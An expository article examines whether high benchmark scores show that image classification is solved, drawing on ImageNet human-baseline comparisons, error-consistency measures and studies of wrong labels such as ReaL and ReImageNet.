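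Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks used to evaluate language models. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of them and at least 0.9 for 14. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Larger ones tended to be less saturated, partly because having more items reduces the standard error used in the formula. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks had private test data. The study excluded image benchmarks and mentions ImageNet only as an example of a test on which most new models score near the ceiling.

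### From a score to the claim

Whichever meaning someone has in mind, a claim about a task needs more support than a claim about a test set. The reasoning from a high score to "the task is solved" can be set out with four premises:

1. The score reaches the right standard.
2. The test labels are correct.
3. The test images represent those that the task will bring.
4. The errors are not concentrated in groups that matter.

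Therefore, the task is solved.

Calling a task solved requires a suitable metric as well as a high enough score. Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate this with top-5 accuracy, which allows five guesses per image. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", a classifier that guesses that breed along with a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan gets full credit. One that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets none, although all five guesses would be plausible for a dog sitting in a street. The threshold also has to suit the use. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that even a perfect measurement can lead to an invalid claim if the threshold does not fit the context or the consequences of a wrong classification.

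The premise about labels is needed because accuracy measures agreement with the labels. If 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a classifier that classifies every image correctly scores 95%. A classifier that scores 97% must have reproduced the wrong label on at least 2% of the images. It may have learned the labellers' habits, as classifiers do when they label ImageNet's pictures of kayaks as "canoe".

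Test images represent the task only if they resemble the images the classifier will be used on and the classifier has not been fitted to them. In the camera-trap study, for example, errors more than doubled at new sites.

Average accuracy also doesn't show where the errors fall. The contest on Asirra's photographs had 12,500 test images, so an accuracy of 98.9% leaves about 138 errors. Suppose 250 of the images showed black cats and all the errors were among them. The classifier would then be wrong about more than half of the black cats and right about every other animal.

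How much each premise matters depends on the task. For someone attacking the Asirra CAPTCHA, the right answer is whatever the website's database contains, so a mislabelled dog does no harm if the classifier gives it the same wrong label. The contest images came from the same collection as Asirra's, so they represented the attacker's task well. Because the website picks its photographs at random, the chance of passing depends only on average accuracy, even if every error involves a black cat. The contest score is therefore good evidence that a program can pass Asirra's basic challenge.

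A high score on labelled shelter photographs is weaker evidence that the program can sort cats from dogs in general than that it can reproduce the shelter's labels. Someone sorting photographs wants to know which animal is pictured, not what a shelter worker entered. Their photographs may have been taken on a phone at night rather than for a shelter's advertisement, and the owner of a black cat will notice if the program repeatedly classifies the cat as a dog.

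### Validity as a property of claims

Psychologists and educational researchers have long faced a similar problem with examinations and intelligence tests. They use the word "validity" for the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. On this view, one test can support a modest conclusion and fail to support an ambitious one. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the idea to benchmarks with a short formula:

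M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) is the measured scores of a set of models F, A is the additional assumptions, and I is the inference someone wants to draw. The symbol ∧ means "and", so the scores support the inference only together with the assumptions. Researchers should state the inference, list the conditions it needs, look for evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

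Freiesleben and Zezulka break a large claim into smaller steps. One step, generalisation, goes from the score on a test set to the expected score on further data from the same source. This step is justified if the test images are independent of the model, are independent random samples from that source, and are numerous enough. The labels need not be correct. If the same procedure would mislabel the next 50,000 images in the same way, a score earned by matching those mistakes will generalise very well.

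Wrong labels become a problem in conceptualisation, the step from benchmarks to the task itself, such as classifying images. This step requires the benchmark to capture the essential aspects of the task, its data to represent the categories adequately and its metric to reflect success. Extrapolation, an intermediate step, requires performance to hold up on other relevant collections of images and under other metrics. The premise that the test images represent the task therefore includes a condition on how images are sampled and a stronger one on performance with images from elsewhere.

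A decision to use the classifier needs further support. The rule for acting on its scores must reflect the harms and benefits of the use, treat relevant subgroups fairly and have no undesirable effects on the wider system compared with the alternatives. The first two conditions correspond roughly to the premises about the standard and about groups. None of the four premises covers the third, which can matter a great deal. For example, once attackers have a good classifier, websites respond by adding safeguards or choosing another puzzle, and an accuracy that was once sufficient may no longer be enough.

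When Freiesleben and Zezulka applied these steps to ImageNet, they found much better support for rankings than for absolute scores. Models that rank higher on ImageNet also tend to rank higher on other image collections, even where all of them lose accuracy. This justifies using ImageNet to track progress in image classification. But calling a task solved is a claim about absolute performance, so reliable rankings are not enough to support it. If one classifier falls from 95% to 85% on new photographs and another falls from 93% to 82%, the first is still ahead, but both may be too inaccurate for the job.

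Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. They distinguish a criterion, which can be measured directly, such as accuracy on photographs of cats and dogs from shelters, from a construct, an abstract ability that can only be inferred, such as visual understanding. A claim about the criterion the benchmark measures mainly needs evidence that the test covers the relevant cases and that the result holds in other settings. A claim about a construct also needs evidence that the test measures that ability and not something else that raises the score, such as a shortcut.

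The consequences of error also affect how much evidence is enough. Salaudeen and colleagues note that the same claim and evaluation can justify a "go" decision in one context and a "no-go" in another. They would require strict conditions and independent replication for a system used in medical triage, but accept lighter evidence for one that plays puzzle games.

The psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues locate validity in the test rather than the claim. They consider a test valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, so that differences in the property cause differences in the scores. They treat how people use the scores as a separate issue. Salaudeen and colleagues reject this account for AI evaluation because it leaves out the decisions that people base on test results. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the two views compatible, with one describing what validity is and the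 other how to establish it.

Akhtar and colleagues write that saturation is not always bad, because if a benchmark was valid, its saturation means that the task can be considered "solved". They cite Salaudeen and colleagues for the notion of validity, but in that framework a benchmark is valid only for particular claims. Here it would have to be valid for the claim that the task is solved, and that again depends on the premises about labels, images and groups.

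Even then, the score would have to reach the right standard. Later in the paper, Akhtar and colleagues say more cautiously that convergence near the ceiling of a valid benchmark "may indicate genuine task mastery". But their index uses the best model's score so far as the ceiling. If five classifiers all scored 91% on an accurately labelled and fully representative set of cats and dogs, the saturation index would be 1, even though each classifier misclassified 90 of every 1,000 photographs.

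## Human accuracy as the standard

Many claims that a task is solved rest on a comparison with people. For ImageNet, that comparison goes back to one person's top-5 error of 5.1%, published in 2014, and a program's 4.94%, published in February 2015.

### Where the human figure came from

To measure human accuracy, Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the names of all 1,000 categories. The list placed similar categories near each other and showed 13 training images for each. The labeller chose five categories per image, as a classifier does under the top-5 rule. Untrained people found this extremely difficult, mainly because they failed to consider categories they did not know were on the list. The researchers therefore relied on two people who had practised on validation images.

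| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images labelled | 1,500 | 258 |
| Annotator's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error on the same images | 6.8% | 5.8% |

The first annotator beat GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 contest, while the second made about twice as many mistakes as GoogLeNet. The figure that people later quoted as human performance is the first annotator's alone. Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the labelling page, put a version of it online that credits "our best annotators" with an error rate of about 5.1%, although only one person reached it.

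He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reported the 4.94% error in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. They wrote that, to their knowledge, it was the first published result to surpass humans on this challenge. They achieved it by combining six networks. Their best single network had a top-5 error of 5.71% on the validation images, worse than the annotator's 5.1%.

The lead of 0.16 percentage points was also too small to mean much. The annotator made 76 mistakes on 1,500 images, and an error rate estimated from a sample of that size has a standard error of about 0.57 points. The same person's error rate on all 100,000 test images could plausibly have been between 4.0% and 6.2%. The comparison supported only the conclusion that a combination of networks had become about as accurate as one trained person on these images, with these labels and five guesses per image.

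He and colleagues cautioned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general. They wrote that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects, in cases that people find trivial. Their own system missed the label for 49% of the "letter opener" images and 38% of the "spotlight" images. Russakovsky and colleagues expected human error to fall if the annotators had more practice or were experts on the animals.

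Writers have sometimes repeated the number without the cautions. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives the error of "a trained human" as about 5% and mentions that people sometimes call lower error rates "super-human". It credits ResNet, which won the 2015 contest with an error of 3.57%, as the first to get below the human figure, although He and colleagues had reported 4.94% in February of that year.

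### Five people and a year of work

The top-5 rule makes some distinctions trivial. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a classifier that can recognise a turtle but not its kind can name all five and always be right. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) scored people and models on multi-label accuracy, which allows one guess per image and counts it as correct if it matches any label that reviewers accepted for the image.

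Three of the researchers first spent three months reviewing 182,597 predictions that 72 models had made on 40,683 images. About half the images came from ImageNet's validation set and the rest from ImageNetV2, a newer set that closely followed ImageNet's procedure. After a six-month break, these three and two colleagues trained on 3,000 other validation images. They practised on difficult groups such as dogs, monkeys and insects, with immediate feedback, and wrote a labelling guide of about 400 pages. A dog-show judge with 20 years' experience helped with the hardest breeds.

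All five then labelled the same 2,000 images, half from each collection, and could consult the guide and 100 training images per category. They spent a median of 26 seconds per image but sometimes as long as 40 minutes, and the whole task took a median of 36 hours. The table gives their multi-label accuracy alongside that of ResNet-50 and the best model tested, FixRes, which was trained on a billion Instagram images. The last two columns cover only the 590 object categories, leaving out animals and other organisms.

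| | ImageNet, all | ImageNetV2, all | ImageNet, objects | ImageNetV2, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |

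Only the latest models came close to the best person on ImageNet as a whole. Shankar and colleagues describe them as on par, but their paired test slightly favours person E over FixRes (p = 0.037). That result is hard to interpret because E was the best of five people and FixRes the best of 72 models. The gap is much clearer on objects, where all five people beat FixRes on both collections and the best of them led by about 4 points on ImageNet and 11 on ImageNetV2. The researchers also put the five people 3 to 9 points ahead of the models of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared.

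All five people co-wrote the study and had helped decide which answers counted as correct. Three of them had also seen the test images about a year earlier. To limit these biases, the researchers hid each person's own answers during the final review and mixed in predictions from the models. Persons D and E had never seen the test images before, and both scored above FixRes. But if the guide described a category wrongly, all five could have made the same mistake and then accepted it as correct. The gaps are for models available by 2020, and later models may have narrowed them.

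### Which human, and under what conditions

About two thirds of the first annotator's 76 errors on ImageNet in 2014 came from gaps in knowledge that further study could fill, rather than from poor eyesight. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 28 errors to fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, and 18 to not knowing that the right category was on the list. Another four arose because 13 example images were too few. Someone who sees only black dogs among the examples of a kelpie, for instance, may wrongly rule out a brown one.

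GoogLeNet made different kinds of errors from the annotator. Only 7 of its 102 errors involved fine distinctions, while 22 occurred because the object was small or thin, such as an ant on a flower stem. None of the annotator's errors had that cause. Shankar and colleagues found a similar contrast between people and models. All five people misclassified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models misclassified the same 27 images, 19 of which showed inanimate objects.

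"Human level" means little until someone says which human. A novice does not know the list of categories, a trained labeller knows the list but not every breed, and a dog judge knows the breeds but may not be able to tell an electric ray from a stingray. The choice also affects when classifiers count as having reached human level. AI Impacts, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), estimates that classifiers took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

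The time people are given also matters. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) showed 90 people distorted or unusual images, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs, and asked them to choose among 16 everyday categories. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further visual processing, because most of the networks process an image in a single pass. Under these conditions, the best of 52 models were more accurate than people on most of the 17 sets of images. This is a fair test of what people recognise at a glance, but it does not show how accurate they would have been with the 26 seconds that Shankar's labellers typically took.

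Finally, the choice of images can favour one side. ImageNet devotes 118 of its 1,000 categories to dogs, by Shankar and colleagues' count, and leaving those out raised the five people's average accuracy by 1.9 points but FixRes's by only about half a point. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses a subtler case, in which Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred photographs step by step until more than half of their participants could no longer name the object. At the last step, people's success rate fell by 0.71 on average, while machine vision algorithms' fell by only 0.14 on the same images. Ullman's team took this as evidence that people use features the algorithms lack. But they had stopped altering each image at the point where people failed. In a later experiment that stopped where a machine failed, a neural network showed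 a moderately large drop and people a small one.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Equal accuracy can hide different mistakes, as it can between two training runs of one network. To measure how far two classifiers' mistakes coincide, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It starts with the share of images that both classifiers get right or both get wrong, c_obs. Two accurate classifiers will agree in this sense on most images by chance alone. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected share is

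c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

κ is 1 if two classifiers fail on exactly the same images, 0 if their errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and negative if they overlap less. If each is right on 95 of 100 images, for example, κ is 1 when they fail on the same five and about −0.05 when they have no errors in common.

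The results that Russakovsky and colleagues published for the first annotator and GoogLeNet make a real example.

| | GoogLeNet right | GoogLeNet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator right | 1,352 | 72 |
| Annotator wrong | 46 | 30 |

Here c_obs is (1,352 + 30) / 1,500, or 0.921. The accuracies are 0.949 and 0.932, so c_exp is 0.888 and κ is 0.30. If the errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about five images instead of 30. Some of the overlap probably comes from the few mislabelled images in this sample, where correct answers are counted as errors.

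A value of 0.30 between a person and a machine looks low, but it should be compared with the value between two people, which also falls short of 1. The two annotators labelled 204 of the same images. Both were right on 174, only the first on 19, only the second on 6 and neither on 5, which gives a κ of about 0.23. This figure is very uncertain because there were so few shared errors.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compared how ten people and sixteen convolutional networks classified the same images. Different people's errors fell on the same images well above the rate expected by chance, and the overlap among networks was even greater. But the overlap between people's errors and networks' errors was close to chance for line drawings and for images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The researchers concluded that people and networks probably use very different strategies.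 A large overlap would not have proved that they use the same strategy, since different strategies can fail on the same images.

In the 2021 study, the gap in error consistency remained even where the best models were more accurate than people. It narrowed on some but not all of the image sets when models were trained on much larger datasets.

More recent work still finds the gap, but its size is less certain. In *LAION-C* (2025), a test of distorted images designed for models trained on web-scale data, error consistency between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. The researchers call the differences "still quite large" compared with the theoretical maximum of 1. But they had only one person's answer for each image, so the data cannot show how consistent people would have been with one another. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that this human baseline changes markedly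 with the degree of distortion, so no single value applies to all images.

The measure is also noisy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculated confidence intervals for published values and found that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but the measure is too unstable to distinguish between models. That calls for caution with studies such as *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), which uses the 2021 image sets to compare eleven mixtures of standard and generative training, each trained twice.

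### Objections to human parity as the bar

Matching human accuracy can be too low a standard where people often fail. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports 823 magnified photographs of skin that every model in the study misclassified. If every image had been equally likely to cause an error, the researchers would have expected at most about three such images. Expert dermatologists also had trouble with the 823 images, and the researchers attribute the errors to ambiguity in the images themselves. A classifier that matched the experts would have the same trouble with these photographs, but a patient needs the right diagnosis, which may require a tissue sample.

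A single person is also a weak standard when several people, or a person working with a machine, could do the task instead. In the 2014 test, only 2.0% of the images were misclassified by both the first annotator and GoogLeNet. Someone who could always tell which of the two was right would have made fewer than half as many mistakes as the annotator alone. Nobody can do that perfectly, but a gain is possible because the two often failed on different images, which can't be seen from their accuracy alone.

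Other uses, such as attacking the Asirra CAPTCHA, do not require human accuracy. Speed can also compensate for errors. At the pace of Shankar and colleagues' labellers, one person would need about 900 hours to sort an archive of 50,000 photographs. An archivist who only wants to find some pictures of lighthouses may prefer a less accurate program that finishes the same day.

Even someone who rejects human accuracy as a threshold can use it to estimate how much accuracy the images and labels allow. Person C scored 99.1% on ImageNet's objects, so unclear photographs and wrong labels can explain at most a small part of FixRes's 5% error there. The people did worst on dogs, and their scores don't show whether those errors came from hard images or wrong labels.

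## Wrong and incomplete labels in the test set

Several groups of researchers have rechecked the labels on ImageNet's validation images to find out how much wrong labels distort scores. Their estimates of the share of wrong labels range from 6% to about 20%, partly because they defined "wrong" differently.

### Using a classifier to find suspect labels

Checking 50,000 labels by hand takes a long time, so Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, let a classifier narrow the search. Their method, confident learning, starts from the probabilities that a classifier gives to images outside its training set. From these it estimates how often images of one category carry the label of another, and so how many labels are wrong in total. It then selects that number of images, starting with the lowest values of

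margin = p(given label) − highest p(any other label)

If a photograph is labelled "cheetah", and the classifier gives "cheetah" a probability of 0.05 and "tiger" 0.90, the margin is −0.85, which is a strong reason to suspect that the label is wrong.

The method selected 5,440 ImageNet images. For each one, five Mechanical Turk workers said whether it showed the given label, the classifier's alternative, both or neither. The researchers counted a label error if fewer than three workers chose the given label, which gave 2,916 errors, or 5.83% of the validation set. This total includes 597 images for which most workers answered "both", so the original label was correct but incomplete. The same procedure found 54 errors in CIFAR-10's test set and 15 in MNIST's. The best programs now misread about 13 of MNIST's test digits, no more than the number of wrong labels.

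The classifier overlooked many errors. Experts later checked a sample of images it had flagged and images it had not, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with the workers' five. They found something wrong with the labels of 16% of the unflagged images, and Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate for the whole validation set to nearly 20%. But more than half of those cases were again images that showed both categories. The experts' figures imply an error rate of about 9% if we count only images that do not show the original label at all.

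Correcting the errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 classifiers on the full test set, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the corrected images alone. NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last place to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn systematic labelling errors more fully and then repeat them on test images. The way they chose the images may explain part of the reversal, because they used a ResNet-50 to find suspected errors and propose corrections. This probably favoured similar networks, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second place.

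### Accepting several labels

A photograph of an ox in front of a barn and a fence has the single original label "ox", so the answer "barn" counts as an error. Multi-label accuracy, the measure that Shankar and colleagues used to compare people with models, removes this penalty but requires a set of accepted labels for each image.

In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) reassessed the labels for the whole validation set, allowing more than one label per image. They collected candidate labels from 19 classifiers, then used 256 expert-labelled images to choose six classifiers whose suggestions covered 97% of the correct labels. If all six agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without further checks. For each of the other 24,889 images, five paid raters said which candidates were present, and a statistical model combined their answers according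 to each rater's estimated reliability. The resulting ReaL ("reassessed labels") set has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. It omits the other 3,163 images because they ended up with no label.

Beyer and colleagues scored the original labels against their new ReaL labels, as if the original labels were a classifier's answers, and found them right for only 90.02% of the images. Two networks did slightly better, Noisy Student with 90.55% and BiT-L with 90.54%. Among the weaker half of the classifiers, one extra point on the original labels went with 0.86 extra points on ReaL, but among the stronger half it went with only 0.51.

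Beyer and colleagues looked at photographs with several correct labels. More than 75% of the images that show a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A classifier that chose at random among the correct labels would match the original label "desktop computer" for about 30% of these images, but the classifier Noisy Student matched it for 71.1%. Beyer and colleagues conclude that the best networks had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet's labelling procedure tends to assign. A network could also beat random choice by naming the most prominent object, so learning the procedure's tendencies may not explain the whole difference.

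ReaL can miss errors that many classifiers share. If all six classifiers had learned to label kayaks as canoes, the researchers would have kept the label "canoe" on an image of a kayak without showing it to a rater.

### Reviewing the remaining mistakes

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed every remaining mistake of one of the best classifiers of the time, a vision transformer with three billion weights. It had a multi-label accuracy of 96.3% on the 20,000 validation images that Shankar and colleagues had relabelled, which left 676 apparent mistakes for a panel of five to examine. In one case, the network had classified a yellow car as a taxi, though only its colour suggested that it was one. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background and accepted the classification after finding pictures of taxis there that were the same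 model and had the same style of number plate.

The panel overturned 298 of the 676 mistakes because the network's answer was right, the image was unclear or the existing label was faulty. This raised the network's accuracy to 97.9%. In most of the 378 remaining mistakes, the network confused similar categories, but the panel rated 41% of them as major, meaning that anyone who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong. In one major mistake, the network mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. The researchers collected 68 major mistakes made by several leading models into a small test set, ImageNet-M. They think future classifiers should get nearly all of it right.

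The panel looked only at answers that had counted as wrong. This review can re-mark some of those answers as correct, but it can't find cases where the classifier matched a wrong label, so it can only raise the score.

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program that sorts mistakes automatically and applied it to 962 classifiers. For each mistake, the program tries explanations from least to most serious and stops at the first that fits. It first checks whether the classifier's answer is a category that overlaps with the label or another object in the picture. Next, it checks whether the answer and the label belong to the same group of categories that an untrained person could confuse, such as a cornet and a French horn. The researchers defined 161 of these groups. The program then looks for an unlisted object that resembles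 the answer, an unusual example of the labelled category, and a category that often appears together with the labelled one. Mistakes that fit none of these explanations count as severe failures.

Missing labels explained up to 60% of a classifier's errors on the original labels. Of the remaining errors, confusions within a group made up as much as 88% for organisms and 50% for manufactured objects. More accurate classifiers also had a smaller proportion of severe failures. Peychev and colleagues take this as a reason to keep using top-1 accuracy, even though it understates how well classifiers do. However, their procedure always counts a mistake with two possible causes as the milder kind, which makes errors look as mild as possible. It also counts confusing two similar mushrooms as a minor error, though that mistake could be dangerous for someone deciding whether to eat one.

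### Relabelling from scratch

In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues published ReImageNet, a new set of labels for all 50,000 validation images. Seven annotators aged 16 to 50 labelled the images after training on deliberately difficult categories. They were not subject experts, but they included dog and car enthusiasts, and the researchers tried to match people to subjects they knew. The annotators typically worked on about seven related categories at a time, so that nobody had to remember all 1,000.

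Before labelling a group, the annotators looked through its images and wrote a definition of each category to match them. For example, WordNet defines "ear, spike, capitulum" as the spike of a grain plant, but most of the images show corn, either on the cob or in other forms. The annotators then drew a box around each object that belonged to a listed category. For each image, they could consult OpenCLIP's 20 highest-scoring categories, with example pictures, and boxes proposed by a detection program.

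At first the annotators had to mark every visible object, but some objects were only a few dozen pixels across and could be recognised only from their surroundings. The labels came to depend on how hard each person looked, so the researchers limited the rule to objects that a viewer notices immediately. The annotators also kept asking whether a toy gun is a gun, and whether a face in a mirror is a face. The team therefore decided that an object that imitates a member of a category, such as a toy or a drawing, gets that category's label with the note "rendition", and an object seen in a mirror gets the note "reflection". People who use the labels can then decide whether toys should count.

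Some corrections required research outside the image. One photograph was originally labelled "Saharan horned viper", but the annotators thought it showed a sidewinder, which non-experts can barely tell apart from the viper. They confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

ReImageNet finds more than one label for 16,666 images (33.3%), compared with 14.9% in ReaL. Volkov and colleagues attribute ReImageNet's high figure to their original rule of marking everything visible. ReImageNet also finds that the original label is wrong for 6,036 images (about 12%). Of these, 1,886 (3.8% of all images) show no listed category, and the other 4,150 show at least one listed category but not the one in the original label.

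The annotators are now rechecking the images using the final rules and suggestions from multimodal models, and the researchers expect only minor changes. An earlier test used difficult images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with the annotators. The annotators accepted its answer or added it to their own about half the time, so even trained people working with suggestions had made many mistakes on such images.

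### Supervised and multimodal models

The new labels raised every model's score, but by very different amounts. The table shows accuracy on the 48,114 images with at least one listed category.

| Model | Type | Original labels | ReImageNet | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal | 70.95% | 77.04% | 6.09 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal | 69.48% | 74.87% | 5.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal | 72.54% | 77.64% | 5.10 |
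| SigLIP2-g | Image and text, like CLIP | 86.74% | 88.99% | 2.25 |
| DINOv3 | Supervised | 86.49% | 87.69% | 1.20 |
| EffNetV2 | Supervised | 87.07% | 88.23% | 1.16 |
| EffNet-L2 | Supervised | 89.82% | 90.52% | 0.70 |
| EVA-02 | Supervised | 91.33% | 91.38% | 0.05 |

Supervised classifiers are trained on ImageNet's own labels, while the multimodal models answered in their own words and a program matched each answer to the nearest category name. Low-scoring models have more room to improve, which does not fully explain why some models gain more than others. SigLIP2-g and DINOv3 have almost the same accuracy on the original labels, yet SigLIP2-g gains nearly twice as much and moves ahead of EffNetV2. Volkov and colleagues conclude that label quality matters more for models that rely less on supervised training.

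EVA-02's overall score barely changes, but its results on separate groups of images show that the wrong labels had affected it.

| Original label | Labels in ReImageNet | Images | EVA-02's accuracy on ReImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | One | 28,685 | 96.91% |
| Correct | Several | 15,279 | 96.68% |
| Wrong | One | 2,763 | 35.58% |
| Wrong | Several | 1,387 | 29.78% |

EVA-02 matched the original label for 91.33% of the 48,114 images, or about 43,940. On the images with a correct original label, it gave about 27,800 + 14,770 = 42,570 answers that ReImageNet accepts. These include every match with a correct original label, so at least 43,940 − 42,570 = 1,370 matches must come from the 4,150 images with a wrong original label. EVA-02 therefore repeated the wrong label for at least about a third of those images. The share would be higher if EVA-02 sometimes named a different object in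 a correctly labelled image, but it can't be more than two thirds, because EVA-02 gave an accepted answer for the other third of the wrongly labelled images. With the new labels, EVA-02 loses credit for repeating wrong labels but gains credit for almost exactly as many other answers.

EVA-02 also often matched the original label of images that show no listed category. It scored 90.73% on all 50,000 images, about 45,365 matches, so it gave the original label for roughly 1,420 of these 1,886 images. That label may often have been the closest category on the list. But if ReImageNet is right, a classifier that named only categories present in the image could match at most 43,964 original labels, or 87.9%, so any higher score requires repeating some of ImageNet's errors.

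A classifier can repeat a labelling error because it learned the error from the labels or because the image is difficult. For example, a person and a classifier could both mistake a sidewinder for a horned viper because the snakes look alike. If difficulty were the only cause, one would expect EVA-02 to do better than GPT-5.4 on these 4,150 images, as it does on the others, but GPT-5.4 gave an accepted answer for 44% of them and EVA-02 for 34%. Training on ImageNet's labels therefore probably taught EVA-02 some of their errors. The comparison is not entirely neutral, because the annotators saw suggestions from OpenCLIP, which may have steered them towards labels that models trained on images and text tend to give.

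### How far the new labels can be trusted

ReImageNet may also be wrong about some images. Its annotators were all Europeans without expert knowledge of wildlife, and a mistake in their definition of a category would affect every image in it. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared ReImageNet with ReaL on 48,912 images, leaving out those ReImageNet's annotators were unsure about.

| | Original label correct in ReaL | Original label wrong in ReaL |
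|---|---|---|
| Correct in ReImageNet | 39,054 | 4,448 |
| Wrong in ReImageNet | 2,402 | 3,008 |

The two agree on 86% of the images, but both accept most of the original labels, so they would agree on 77% by chance. The formula for error consistency gives a κ of about 0.39. Both reject the original label for 6% of the images, and at least one rejects it for 20%.

Of the 5,410 labels that are wrong according to ReImageNet, 44% are correct according to ReaL, so some of EVA-02's apparent repeated errors may be correct answers. But ReaL kept any original label that all six of its classifiers had given, so it would also have kept errors that all six had learned. Someone would have to check the 2,402 images carefully to determine which set is right more often.

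The choice of labels can change a classifier's score by several points. Volkov and colleagues scored EVA-02 against three earlier sets of labels and against ReImageNet's labels for the same images. For each score, they left out images with no valid label in that set.

| Earlier set of labels | Images | EVA-02 on the earlier labels | EVA-02 on ReImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReaL | 50,000 | 91.39% | 91.38% |
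| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 96.34% | 91.18% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 84.70% | 91.01% |

EVA-02's multi-label accuracy is highest on the labels of Shankar and colleagues, who rejected the original label for about 2% of the images, and lowest on those of Tsipras and colleagues, whose workers rejected it for about 15%. Multi-label accuracy therefore means little unless the label set is named. The human scores of 91% to 97% described earlier used the labels of Shankar and colleagues, so they aren't comparable with EVA-02's 91% on ReImageNet.

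Another objection is that accepting any of several labels is too lenient. A classifier that answers "car wheel" for a photograph of a sports car gets full credit, although most people would say the picture shows a car. On the images with several labels, EVA-02 gave an accepted label 91.11% of the time but named the largest object only 58.80% of the time. However, its score was only slightly higher on images with six or more labels (92.27%) than on images with one (91.52%), probably because crowded scenes are harder.

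Volkov and colleagues ran a stricter test on 38,628 crops from the images, each containing exactly one labelled object. EVA-02's accuracy was 77.81% on the crops and 91.43% on whole images. The leniency of the whole-image test may account for some of this gap, but cropping also removes context and produces pictures unlike the whole photographs that supervised classifiers train on.

### Test sets made from failures

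When a benchmark no longer separates the best classifiers, researchers often make a harder one from the images that classifiers still get wrong. But classifiers also appear to fail when the label is wrong, so such a selection collects mislabelled images. Guo describes the effect with the formula

θ = πc / f

where π is the share of wrong labels in the original collection, c is the share of the mislabelled images that the selection keeps, f is the share of all images that it keeps, and θ is the share of wrong labels among the images it keeps. If a selection keeps half of the mislabelled images but only a tenth of all images, wrong labels become five times as common.

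Guo tested 66 supervised classifiers on ImageNet's validation images. For 1,892 images, none of the classifiers gave the original label. ReImageNet's annotators had reached a decision on 1,833 of these, and 61% of those had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all decided images. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% had a correct label and a single object, as images in a hard test should. With ReaL's labels, the share with a wrong label was 69%.

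Mislabelled images were about 13 times as likely as correctly labelled ones to have a label that none of the 66 classifiers predicted. But for about four fifths of the mislabelled images, at least one classifier predicted the incorrect test-set label. Checking only the images whose labels no classifier predicts therefore misses many of the errors that classifiers have learned.

The effect appears in ImageNet-Hard, a published benchmark of images that a CLIP model misclassified in all of 324 crops. About half of the images came from ImageNet's validation set. Guo matched 5,464 of these validation images to a decided ReImageNet annotation and found that for 32% of them, none of the answers the benchmark accepts was correct.

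ImageNet-A is a counter-example. Its makers also kept photographs that a classifier had got wrong, but people then picked out clear pictures of a single object. A volunteer who labelled 200 of the images for Guo, without seeing any model's answers, could judge 140 of the labels and found 10% of those wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. The true share among all 200 could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on the 60 the volunteer could not judge.

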